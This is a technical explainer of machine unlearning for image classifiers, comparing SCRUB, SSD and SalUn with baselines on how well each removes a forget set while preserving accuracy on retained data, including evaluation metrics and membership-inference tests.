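# SCRUB, SSD and SalUn: limiting collateral damage in machine unlearning

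## What unlearning must remove, what it must keep, and how both are measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen parts of its training data. Privacy law prompted much of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask companies to delete their data, but deleting a photograph doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Engineers also want to undo the effects of wrong labels, outdated records and examples planted by attackers.

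Removal is hard to confine because a neural network keeps no separate record of each training example. Every example has shifted weights (the adjustable numbers that determine the network's outputs) on which other examples also depend, so an edit aimed at one group of images can worsen the model's answers on the rest. Collateral damage is the harm that unlearning does to anything outside the data it should remove. Three methods from 2023 try to limit it. SCRUB (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*) holds the model's outputs near their old values on the data it should keep. SSD, or selective synaptic dampening (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*), shrinks a small share of the weights. SalUn, or saliency unlearning (Fan, Liu and colleagues, *SalUn*), changes only selected weights.

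### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The forget set consists of the training examples whose influence the model's owner wants to remove. The retain set is the rest of the training data, on which the model should still perform well. The retrained reference is a new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers use it as the standard for judging methods that need less compute, because no forget-set example has influenced its weights.

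Retraining takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Fan and colleagues needed about 42 minutes to retrain ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, while the approximate methods they compared took between a few seconds and about three minutes. A single 42-minute run is manageable, but deletion requests keep arriving, and each would require a new run. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the same team left the retrained reference out of one comparison because it would have taken too much computing. Retraining also requires the owner to store the whole retain set, which Foster and colleagues wanted to avoid.

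Two training runs on the same data end with different weights, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. The formal definition that Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, adopt therefore compares distributions of models. Let P be the distribution that retraining produces and Q the one that unlearning produces. For every set B of possible weight settings, the definition requires

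P(B) ≤ e^ε · Q(B) + δ and Q(B) ≤ e^ε · P(B) + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. For most fast methods on deep networks, nobody knows how large ε and δ are. SCRUB, SSD and SalUn all lack a guarantee of this kind, so the evidence for them is empirical.

### Two targets for the forget set

Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the edited model classifies correctly, and forget error is 100% minus that share. Papers aim for one of two levels of forget error, and Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. Someone removing a bias or a wrong label wants the highest possible forget error, because the labels in the forget set are the answers the model should stop giving. Someone deleting a user's data for privacy wants the forget error to match that of the retrained reference.

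The two targets coincide for some forget sets, such as an entire class. The retrained reference was never trained on that label, so it gets every example wrong and its forget error is 100%. For a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the reference's forget error in Fan and colleagues' experiments was only 5.24%, because it had trained on thousands of similar images. If only part of a class is removed, the reference's forget error can fall anywhere in between. Foster and colleagues used a version of CIFAR with 20 broad classes and removed one narrow category at a time. Their retrained ResNet-18 still classified 10.74% of the removed rockets correctly, and 91.47% of the removed sea pictures.

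Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that for n randomly drawn forget examples, the retrained reference's forget accuracy and test accuracy differ by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With 5,000 examples and a difference of three percentage points, the bound is about 1 in 4,000. The SalUn experiment is consistent with this, as the reference scored 94.76% on the random forget set and 94.26% on the test set. A method that drives accuracy on a random forget set far below test accuracy has therefore moved away from the reference, even if it seems to have forgotten thoroughly. The same holds beyond image labels. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), the retrained model answered 77–85% of the forget questions, since some answers follow from the retained data.

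*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using "untraining" for undoing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, which is the privacy problem, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples illustrate, including instances outside the forget set. The reference for unlearning is a model trained without any instance of the concept. Most tests of SCRUB, SSD and SalUn on classifiers compare against a model retrained without the forget set, so they test untraining, except when the forget set contains a full class and the two tasks merge.

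### How over-forgetting gives the deleted data away

A model over-forgets when it does worse on the forget set than the retrained reference does. Foster and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which an edited model classifies a Boeing aircraft as a mushroom. A model that recognises other aircraft would not make that mistake just because it was never trained on this photograph, so an observer can tell from the error that the photograph was deleted. The literature calls this the Streisand effect. In Foster and colleagues' own test with 100 random CIFAR-10 images, a method that trains on wrong labels lowered accuracy on the forget set to 59.04%, compared with 94.10% for the retrained reference.

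A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in the training data. In the basic version that Kurmanji and colleagues use, a simple classifier is trained to distinguish forget examples from test examples by the edited model's losses (penalties for wrong or unsure answers). It then classifies new losses, half from each group. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier cannot tell deleted examples from examples that were not used in training.

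They ran this attack after removing 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet. It reached 65.33% against the original model and 54.00% against the retrained reference. Against SCRUB, which had pushed the forget error very high, it reached 78.00%, so the deleted images were easier to identify after unlearning than before. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint with a more ordinary forget error lowered this to 58.67%. On All-CNN, a second network, the attack reached 54.30% against SCRUB and no such correction was needed, so the risk of over-forgetting depends on the network as well as the method.

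For language models, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists stock refusals and sudden jumps in how improbable the model rates a text as strong signs that the text belonged to the forget set. An attacker who can query the model both before and after the deletion can also compare the two versions. Even a perfect match with the retrained reference offers little protection against this, because the attacker uses the change between versions to infer what was deleted. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) reports that such an attack inferred the membership of deleted examples with an AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) against a model that generalised well.

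### Accuracies, run time and the membership score

Most papers on image classifiers report some of the five measures that Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) put together in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*. The first is forget error, which they confusingly call "unlearning accuracy" although it is an error rate. Retained accuracy is the share of correct answers on the retain set, and test accuracy is the share on unseen data. When the forget set is a whole class, they leave that class out of the test data, because otherwise successful removal would lower test accuracy. The other two measures are run time and a membership score.

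Jia and colleagues warn that a higher value on any of these measures is not necessarily better, because the aim is to come close to the retrained reference. Some loss of performance outside the forget set is correct, since training on less data makes a worse model. When Fan and colleagues retrained without half of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 91.72%, compared with 94.26% when they left out only a tenth.

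The membership score differs from the basic attack described above. A classifier first learns to separate retain-set examples from test examples by the edited model's confidence. It then labels the forget set, and the score is the fraction of forget examples it labels as non-training data. For the retrained reference, every forget example is non-training data, so a perfect attack would score 100%. When the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the attack scored only 12.88% on the reference. Because the attack is this weak, an edited model's score is meaningful only when compared with the reference's score.

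The membership figure in the SSD paper runs in the opposite direction, with 93.40% for the original ResNet-18 and 1.04% for the retrained one on the rocket class of CIFAR-100. Comparing numbers across papers without checking the direction will mislead. Both kinds of score are also averages over many examples, so they can miss badly exposed individuals. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes this point and argues for attacks on each example separately.

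### The average gap and what it can hide

The average gap gives researchers a single number for ranking methods. It averages the absolute differences between the edited model and the retrained reference on several measures, usually the three accuracies and the membership score. SalUn's average gap for forgetting a random half of CIFAR-10 is calculated as follows.

| Measure | Retrained reference | SalUn | Difference |
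|---|---|---|---|
| Forget error | 7.91 | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Retained accuracy | 100.00 | 94.28 | 5.72 |
| Test accuracy | 91.72 | 89.29 | 2.43 |
| Membership score | 19.29 | 16.99 | 2.30 |

The four differences add up to 10.61, so their average is 2.65, the smallest average gap of the nine methods compared. Yet SalUn lost 5.72 points of retained accuracy, and only one of the other eight methods lost more. Its near-perfect forget error offset this loss in the average. Fine-tuning on the retain set lost only 0.04 points of retained accuracy but had an average gap of 6.79, mostly because of its membership score. Part of that gap came from test accuracy that was 2.5 points better than the reference's, because the average uses absolute differences and so improvements also increase it.

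Zhao and colleagues' "tug-of-war" score multiplies three terms instead of averaging the gaps. Each term is one minus the accuracy difference on the forget, retain or test set, so 1 is a perfect match. On the results just given, SalUn scores about 0.92. Random labelling without SalUn's restriction, which ranked behind SalUn with an average gap of 6.65, scores about 0.96. The ranking reverses because the product leaves out the membership score, where random labelling was 22.66 points from the reference. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on a public unlearning competition, found little discussion of how to combine measures and no clear reason to prefer one formula. The average gap is still used, for instance in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), and where it is reported, retained accuracy is worth checking separately.

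### Looking inside with a linear probe

Accuracies and membership scores depend on the model's outputs, whereas a linear probe tests what information remains in its internal features. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to freeze the edited network, record its internal features for a set of images, and train a logistic regression (a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the features) to recognise the supposedly forgotten class. If the probe succeeds, the features still contain easily readable information about the class.

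An extreme case shows why a model's outputs can't establish whether it has unlearned a class. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) considers a classifier with the output for one class switched off. Forget accuracy drops to zero, and every retained image that was classified correctly still is, because the switched-off class was not the model's top choice for those images. Unlearning therefore looks flawless by forget error and retained accuracy, but the hidden features are unchanged, so every probe of them gives the same result as before.

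Probe results also need to be compared with the retrained reference, since features that a network has learned from trucks and birds may help it recognise aeroplanes. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's internal changes agree with retraining, and treats output measures as useful but insufficient on their own. The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, of the 170 models that still worked properly, 132 had moved closer to the reference in forget and retained accuracy, but 159 had moved farther from it in their internal activations.

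### Three unrestricted baselines

Almost every paper compares its method with three simple procedures that place no special limit on what changes.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The update is w ← w + η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the forget-set loss and η is the step size. This rule doesn't use the retain set, and it has no stopping point because the usual classification loss has no upper limit.

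Random labelling gives each forget example a random wrong label and trains the model on these pairs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could harm performance on the retain set, because training the model to confidently misclassify a forget image will tend to change its predictions for retained images that lie close to it in the model's internal features.

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set and leaves out the forget set. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on.

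Fan and colleagues applied all three to a ResNet-18 that had to forget one class of CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages except the run time and the average gap, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Forget error | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership score | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 100.00 | 100.00 | 92.47 | 100.00 | 0 | 41.93 |
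| Gradient ascent | 99.91 | 38.92 | 38.18 | 99.98 | 28.87 | 0.13 |
| Random labelling | 89.33 | 99.92 | 94.52 | 100.00 | 3.20 | 2.45 |
| Fine-tuning | 31.69 | 99.92 | 94.78 | 93.53 | 19.29 | 2.28 |

Gradient ascent removed the class in about eight seconds but reduced accuracy on the retained data by about 61 points. Fine-tuning avoided this damage, but the model still recognised more than two thirds of the images it should have forgotten. Random labelling came much closer to the reference than either method. But when the same team removed a random tenth of the data, random labelling produced a membership score of 37.36%, compared with 12.88% for the reference, which suggests over-forgetting.

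Gradient ascent's results vary across experiments, so its row shows only one possible outcome. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Jia and colleagues obtained 81.47% forget error with 90.33% retained accuracy, a milder version of the same trade-off. For the random tenth of CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues' gradient ascent reached a forget error of only 0.69%, well below the reference's 5.24%. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones across many settings and found that most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs seemed to succeed when there were only ten random images to forget, but anyone using the method would have needed to know the right step size and stopping point in advance.

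Unlearning methods can limit collateral damage through the model's outputs, through its weights, or through repair steps after forgetting. SCRUB trains the edited model to match the original model's output probabilities on the retain set while moving away from them on the forget set. It finishes with several repair steps, which train further on the retain set to restore what forgetting has harmed. SSD and SalUn restrict which weights change. SSD shrinks those that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, and SalUn blocks updates to weights whose forget-set gradients are small. SSD has no repair steps, so its user can discard the training data after a single pass, while SalUn trains on the retain set throughout the edit.

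## SCRUB: staying close to the original model's outputs, with repair steps

Kurmanji and colleagues presented SCRUB at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2023. The method lets every weight change but restricts the model's outputs. It starts with two copies of the original model, a teacher that stays frozen and a student that is trained until it has forgotten the forget set. The student then replaces the original model.

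### Building the objective

SCRUB uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the student has moved from the teacher on a given image. If the teacher gives class k the probability p_k and the student gives it q_k, the divergence is

d = Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k / q_k).

It is zero when the two models agree on every class and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives a picture the probabilities 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for fox, and the student gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Then

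d = 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.08 · ln(0.08/0.60) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.989 − 0.161 − 0.032 ≈ 0.80.

The cat term dominates because the teacher's probabilities are the weights in the sum. As the student's probability for cat approaches zero, d grows without limit.

Kurmanji and colleagues started by simply maximising the average of d over the forget set. The student forgot, but its performance on the retain set fell as well. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) later criticised a whole class of unlearning methods for this weakness, a loss that drives forgetting with nothing to supervise what the model keeps. SCRUB's remedy is stay-close distillation, a second term that keeps d small on the retain set. Finally, the team added the ordinary classification loss on the retain set's labels (cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class). The full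 objective is to minimise

α · (average d over the retain set) + γ · (average label loss over the retain set) − (average d over the forget set),

where Kurmanji and colleagues' α and γ set the strength of the two protective terms.

These two terms overlap but measure different things. If the student swaps the probabilities of dog and fox in the example and leaves cat at 0.90, the label loss for a cat picture stays at 0.105, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. The divergence, however, rises from 0 to about 0.08. Stay-close distillation therefore also keeps the student's probabilities for the incorrect classes close to the original model's, which training on labels alone does not do.

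However, the teacher trained on the forget set, so its probabilities for retained images may carry traces of the data that the owner wants to remove, and the stay-close term preserves those traces. A model retrained without the forget set would give somewhat different probabilities for the same images.

### Alternating epochs and final repair

Optimising all the terms together was difficult because the loss oscillated. Training on the forget set and training on the retain set change the same weights, so the two aims interfere. Patel (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, describes the conflict in general terms: opposing gradients can cancel each other, or training on the retain loss can restore what the forget loss has just removed.

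SCRUB therefore does the two jobs in separate epochs, or passes through a data set. In a forget epoch, the student moves away from the teacher on the forget set. In the retain epoch that follows, it moves back towards the teacher on the retain set and also trains on the labels. After a fixed number of these rounds, the student goes through several more epochs, all of them retain epochs, to repair any remaining damage. Kurmanji and colleagues compare this arrangement to the tricks that stabilise generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other.

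Most updates happen in the retain epochs. To remove 100 CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet, the team used batches of 16 forget images and 64 retained ones. With 40,000 training images, this gives 7 updates per forget epoch and 624 per retain epoch. The team chose the two batch sizes separately to control this ratio. They also lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) during training, which they considered crucial for limiting the oscillation.

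The description of SCRUB includes final repair epochs, but it is unclear how often they took place. The appendix lists the number of forget and retain epochs for twelve experiments, and the two numbers are equal in six of them. If the list counts all retain epochs, those six runs ended with an ordinary retain epoch and had no extra repair.

### What starts the forgetting

The forgetting term has an odd property at the start of training. The following derivation does not come from Kurmanji and colleagues' paper.

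Let z_k be the student's logit for class k, meaning the raw score that the network converts into a probability by q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The teacher's probabilities are constants, so only the part −Σ_i p_i · ln q_i of the divergence depends on the logits. The derivative of ln q_i with respect to z_k is 1 − q_k if i = k and −q_k otherwise. Because the teacher's probabilities add up to 1,

∂d/∂z_k = q_k − p_k.

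*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) gives the same formula for the gradient of this divergence. In the cat example, the gradient is (−0.60, 0.52, 0.08), so a forget update lowers the score for cat and raises the other two. But the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so every q_k equals p_k and the divergence is at its minimum. The gradient is then zero for every class and, by the chain rule, for every weight, which means gradient ascent can't change the student from this starting point.

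This changes once the weights have moved by even a small amount δ. The divergence is then approximately ½ · δᵀFδ, where the matrix F depends on how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights. Its gradient is Fδ, which is proportional to the displacement. Forget updates therefore cannot create a difference between student and teacher, but they can enlarge an existing one, at first exponentially.

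Something else has to move the student from its starting point. The label loss on the retain set cannot do this, because Kurmanji and colleagues' pseudocode begins with a forget epoch. Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every update, may be the cause. The larger experiments used a decay of 0.0005. With plain gradient descent and the starting learning rate, also 0.0005, this shrinks a weight by about one part in four million per step. The small experiments used a decay of 0.1 and the optimiser Adam, which rescales small gradients into steps of normal size, so the student would leave its starting point much sooner.

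Batch normalisation layers, which the networks in these experiments contain, could push the student's outputs away from the teacher's more strongly. These layers rescale their inputs using the current batch's mean and variance during training and stored averages during evaluation. If the student runs in training mode and the teacher in evaluation mode, their outputs differ on the first batch even though their weights are identical. The pseudocode does not specify which mode each model uses.

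These layers can also do harm. Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *PURGE*, found that in their own unlearning method, single-class batches overwrote the layers' stored averages, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.6% within a few hundred updates. Freezing the layers solved the problem. They warn that any method that trains on single-class batches may have the same problem, and most of SCRUB's tests removed images of one class.

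If batch normalisation is frozen and there is no weight decay, the first forget epoch in SCRUB's original order is likely to do almost nothing. Forgetting cannot begin until the label loss moves the student in the first retain epoch. The version of SCRUB in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) avoids this by starting with a retain epoch.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out, for language models, that a retain loss that keeps the model close to the original has zero gradient at initialisation, so the forget loss determines the first changes. SCRUB's stay-close term has the same property, so it begins to protect the retain set only after the model's outputs on that set have moved away from the teacher's.

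### NegGrad+ and Bad Teacher

Kurmanji and colleagues compared SCRUB with several methods, two of which resemble it closely. NegGrad+ is their own improvement on gradient ascent. It descends the label loss on the retain set and ascends it on the forget set at the same time, by minimising

β · (average retain loss) − (1 − β) · (average forget loss).

This method has no teacher, and its gradient is not zero at the start. For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the gradient of the label loss is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02), so forgetting begins with the first update. The method is difficult to balance because training soon exploded at small values of β, so the team set β to 0.95 in the small experiments and 0.9999 in the larger ones.

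As Jawandhia and colleagues describe it, Bad Teacher trains the student to copy two teachers: the original model on the retain set, and an "incompetent" teacher, which gives random outputs, on the forget set. This gives the student specific outputs to match on the forget set, whereas SCRUB only pushes it away from the original model's outputs. The student can stop changing once it matches them, so the forgetting term cannot grow forever. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a variant for language models in which the incompetent teacher is a smaller model that may not have memorised the text.

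Random outputs are rarely the right target for privacy. A model retrained without a randomly chosen forget set still classifies most of those images correctly, and its mistakes tend to be between similar classes. Jawandhia and colleagues tried pushing the forget outputs towards equal probabilities for all classes, which resembles the output of an untrained network, and found that membership inference attacks detected the change surprisingly easily. *RULER* (2026) tested an adapted Bad Teacher with one random teacher and the true labels on the retain set. This method passed every output-based test, but when the forget set was 1% of the data, it moved the forgotten records farther from the retained ones in the network's internal representations than gradient ascent, fine-tuning, NegGrad+ or SCRUB did.

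### Wrong labels and deleted images

SCRUB's clearest success is in unlearning mislabeled training images. Kurmanji and colleagues used CIFAR-5, a cut-down version of CIFAR-10 with five classes and 100 training images per class. They swapped the labels of 50 images from class 0 and 50 from class 1, trained a model on the resulting dataset, and used exactly those 100 images as the forget set. Interclass test error is the share of test images from the two confused classes that the model misclassifies.

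For a ResNet, this error was 56.0% before unlearning and 24.0% for the retrained reference. SCRUB reduced it to 19.0%, NegGrad+ to 47.5% and Bad Teacher to 47.3%, while the best of the other methods reached 37.5%. SCRUB's error was far lower than its competitors', but these results don't reliably show that it does better than retraining. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for SCRUB, and on All-CNN SCRUB's error was higher than the reference's, at 26.0% compared with 19.0%.

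The team repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 wrong labels in each of the two classes. For a ResNet, SCRUB's interclass test error was 15.1%, against 14.8% for the reference and 31.2% before unlearning. NegGrad+ ended at 41.1%, worse than the original model, and misclassified about a fifth of the retained images from the two classes. SCRUB removed nearly all of the original model's confusion between the classes, even though it copied that contaminated teacher's outputs on the retain set.

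In a second group of tests, the team removed the influence of correctly labelled images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using either all of class 5 or only 100 of its images. They treated these tests as removing biases, so a higher forget error is better. The figures are percentages, with the paper's retain and test errors converted to accuracies.

| Method | Class: forget error | Class: retained accuracy | Class: test accuracy | 100 images: forget error | 100 images: retained accuracy | 100 images: test accuracy |
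|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 29.7 | 100.0 | 82.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 82.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 91.3 | 98.3 | 82.2 | 53.7 | 95.9 | 77.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 94.7 | 88.7 | 80.4 | 34.7 | 85.5 | 76.5 |
| SCRUB | 100.0 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 82.0 |

SCRUB forgot more and did less damage than NegGrad+ and Bad Teacher in both tests. With 100 images to forget, NegGrad+ lost about five points of test accuracy relative to the reference, while SCRUB lost less than one. Bad Teacher had the largest losses on the retain set, but Kurmanji and colleagues wrote their own version of it because the original code was not available. They trained it on the whole retain set instead of the 30% its developers had used, because using 30% gave high test errors.

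SCRUB kept its advantage on a larger network, VGG16, which has about 138 million weights. After removing one class of CIFAR-100, SCRUB had a forget error of 100% and a retain error of 0.8%, while NegGrad+ had 49.5% and 6.9%. SCRUB's speedup over retraining was less consistent. It ran seven to eight times faster with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but only about twice as fast on Lacuna-10, a set of face photographs of ten celebrities.

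Two features of the experiments tend to make the results look better. The team switched off data augmentation (random changes to the training images that reduce memorisation), so the original models had overfitted more than a modern classifier would. They also counted a method as a "top performer" if its 95% confidence interval overlapped with that of the method with the best average. Each experiment had three runs, so these intervals are wide, which makes it easier for every method to qualify. Later comparisons did not always place SCRUB first. *MU-Bench* (2024), for example, names random labelling and SalUn as the most effective general methods.

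### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

If the retrained reference has a forget error of 30%, an unlearned model with a forget error of 70% is suitable for removing a bias but has forgotten too much for a privacy deletion. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a procedure called rewinding and called the combination SCRUB+R.

There is no retrained model to supply the target forget error, so the model owner estimates it from validation images that the model never trained on and that have the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only images of class 5, so does the validation set. SCRUB saves a checkpoint after every epoch. At the end of training, the owner measures the student's error on the validation images and returns to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to it.

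The reasoning is that the final student has forgotten as much as it ever will, so any correct answers on the validation images must come from generalising from the retain set. The retrained reference would have to classify the forget set in the same way. This is plausible as long as unlearning hasn't damaged the model's general ability to recognise that class. If it has, the validation error is too high, which makes the target too high as well.

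Rewinding lowered the attacker's accuracy from 78.0% to 58.7% after the 100-image deletion from a ResNet. It did no measurable harm to performance on the retain set, and test error rose by only half a point. The correction was coarse, though. In the same runs, forget error fell from 71.7% to 19.3%, ten points below the reference's 29.3%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across three runs. The team lists five forget epochs for this setting, so with one checkpoint per epoch, it had few intermediate models to choose from.

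The attack accuracy of 54.3% on All-CNN is less certain, because the paper's appendix lists that figure for removing a whole class. For removing the 100 images, the appendix lists 51.0% before rewinding and 49.3% after. Either way, the attack did little better than guessing.

When the number of deleted images of one class varied from 100 to 200, rewinding was mainly useful for the smaller forget sets. With fewer deletions, more of the class stays in the retain set and over-forgetting is easier to spot. But rewinding can fail when the forget set is tiny. With only ten images to forget on VGG16, it lowered the forget error from 45% to 40%, still about twice the reference error of 19%.

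Rewinding also cannot help when the final forget error is too low, because forget error starts near zero and usually rises during SCRUB, so earlier checkpoints have forgotten even less. Kurmanji and colleagues attribute this failure to their tuning, which avoids harm to the retained and validation data and can therefore stop training too early. All-CNN on Lacuna-10 may be an example. After SCRUB was supposed to have removed 100 face photographs, the forget error was still 0%, rewinding changed nothing, and the attack reached 57.7%, close to the 59.0% it had reached against the original model. The reference's forget error was only 0.3%, so the problem would have been hard to detect from the error rate alone. The attack uses losses, which can differ even when every answer is correct.

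Even a well-chosen checkpoint matches the reference only on average. Georgiev, Park and colleagues tracked individual forget examples through a SCRUB run and found that, at different times, the examples reached the loss they would have under a retrained model and then overshot it. At any single stopping point, some examples have therefore passed that loss while others have yet to reach it.

### Which parts of SCRUB matter

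Kurmanji and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and plotted the errors during training on CIFAR-5 and Lacuna-5, a similarly small set of faces. With forget epochs alone, the errors on retained and validation data rose along with the forget error. With too few forget epochs, the forget error rose and then fell again, because the continuing retain epochs made the student relearn the forgotten images. The complete schedule reached a good balance, but alternating equal numbers of forget and retain epochs for longer, without the final repair epochs, never did.

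Leaving out the label loss on the retain set had a smaller effect. Including it protected performance slightly but consistently, though it sometimes lowered the forget error. The team also varied α and γ across 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The retain error stayed low throughout, and several combinations also gave the desired forget error.

These experiments support the alternating schedule better than they support the idea of a student that selectively disobeys its teacher. None of them removes the stay-close term while keeping the label loss and the alternating epochs, and the smallest α in the sweep is 0.1. NegGrad+ is the closest comparison to SCRUB without a teacher, but it also uses a different forgetting term and trains on both sets at once, so it is unclear which difference causes its worse results. Ordinary repair training on the retain set may provide much of the protection, with matching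 the teacher's probabilities adding only a little.

### The costs of working through outputs

SCRUB needs the retain set for every retain epoch, so an owner who has discarded the training data cannot use it. Rewinding also requires suitable validation images. SCRUB needs tuning too, and its developers chose the batch sizes and the number of epochs separately for each combination of network, data set and type of deletion. They list the instability of the objective as one of its limitations.

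The forgetting term is one source of that instability because it doesn't specify how far the student should move. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) applied a similar pair of KL terms to a speech generator and found that the unbounded one tended to harm the model's performance. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) measured the same divergence in language models and obtained the best trade-offs when it was moderately large on the forget set. Very large and very small values both gave worse unlearning, which suggests that maximising the divergence is the wrong goal. *f-SCRUB* keeps the overall method but replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance between probability distributions.

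SCRUB also gives no guarantee about the retain set. Its protective terms penalize damage, but a forget update can still raise the retain loss by any amount before the next retain epoch repairs it. Jawandhia and colleagues make this criticism of both SCRUB and NegGrad+. Their own method compares each forget update with the gradient of the retain loss and removes any conflicting part of the update. To first order, sufficiently small steps then do not raise the retain loss. This guarantee covers only the loss on the retained data and gives little assurance about how completely the model has forgotten.

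A deeper limit is that SCRUB controls the student's outputs without directly constraining its weights. Many different weights can produce nearly the same probabilities on the same images, and the student starts from weights that encode the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested an idealised case in which a language model learned to imitate another that had never encountered the unwanted information. A few steps of further training still brought the removed abilities back. When the student instead started with random weights and imitated an unlearned model, it learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted abilities. Starting from the original model's weights lets SCRUB use much less compute than retraining, but it may also allow further training to recover what was removed.

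## SSD: shrinking the weights that matter mainly to the forget set

SSD edits the weights directly and does no training. Foster and colleagues build on evidence that large networks memorise individual training examples. If some weights mostly store such examples, shrinking those weights should remove the examples and leave general knowledge intact. In their illustration, a model may still recognise a person in a photograph, as long as it can no longer identify her as Jane Smith.

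### Fisher importance

For a weight θ_i and a data set D, Fisher importance is

I_D,i = average over D of (∂ ln p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²,

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y of image x. The derivative measures how quickly the logarithm of this probability changes as the weight changes. Squaring is necessary because training ends near a point where the gradients of different examples cancel out. If one image has a gradient of +3 and another has −3, the average gradient is 0, which would suggest that the weight is irrelevant. The average squared gradient is 9.

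Near the end of training, moving a weight by a small amount δ raises the average loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature (second derivative) of the loss. Finding the curvature takes a lot of computation in a large network, so Fisher importance approximates it with ordinary gradients. The approximation ignores how weights work together. It also holds only for small changes, whereas SSD removes most of a selected weight's value.

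The idea behind SSD comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn. Elastic weight consolidation, a continual learning method, penalises changes to weights that are important for the old tasks. SSD uses the same measure of importance to find weights that it can change safely.

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares the different ways programs calculate Fisher importance. The exact version averages over every possible label, weighted by the model's own probabilities, so it needs a separate gradient for each class. The empirical version, which is the formula above, uses only the correct label. A cruder batched version averages the gradients of a batch of images before squaring, so opposite gradients can cancel. On a handwritten-digit benchmark, elastic weight consolidation worked about equally well with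 all of them, but the batched version needed a penalty setting orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Van de Ven therefore advises against copying settings from another paper unless the implementations match.

The warning also applies to SSD. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* that SSD's original code uses the batched version, although the formula in the SSD paper squares each example's gradient.

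### Fisher Forgetting

An older method uses Fisher importance to decide where to add random noise. In Fisher Forgetting, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, replace each weight with

θ_i + c · I_R,i^(−1/4) · n_i,

where I_R,i is the weight's importance to the retain set, n_i is a random number from a standard normal distribution and c sets the strength. Weights that the retain set hardly needs receive more noise. However, the fourth root makes this protection weak, since a weight that is 10,000 times less important receives only ten times as much noise. Every weight changes, including those on which the retain set depends most. The formula also leaves out importance to the forget set, so a weight that matters to neither set receives a lot of noise for no benefit.

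Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on a small network pretrained on CIFAR-100. After it removed one class of CIFAR-10, the forget error was 100%, the retain error was 2.6%, and the test error was 23.7%, compared with 21.1% for the retrained reference. When it removed 100 images of one class instead, the retain error rose to 8.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across three runs, while the reference made no errors on the retain set.

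### From pruning to dampening

Foster and colleagues derive SSD by fixing the simplest rule for removing the forget set's influence, which is to zero every weight that has any importance to that set. This rule would destroy the model because almost every weight has some importance to the forget set.

The first fix prunes a weight only if its importance to the forget set is more than α times its importance to the retain set. This spares weights that are important to both sets, but it sets a weight barely above the threshold to zero, just like one far above it. The second fix therefore shrinks each selected weight in proportion to how specialised it is to the forget set.

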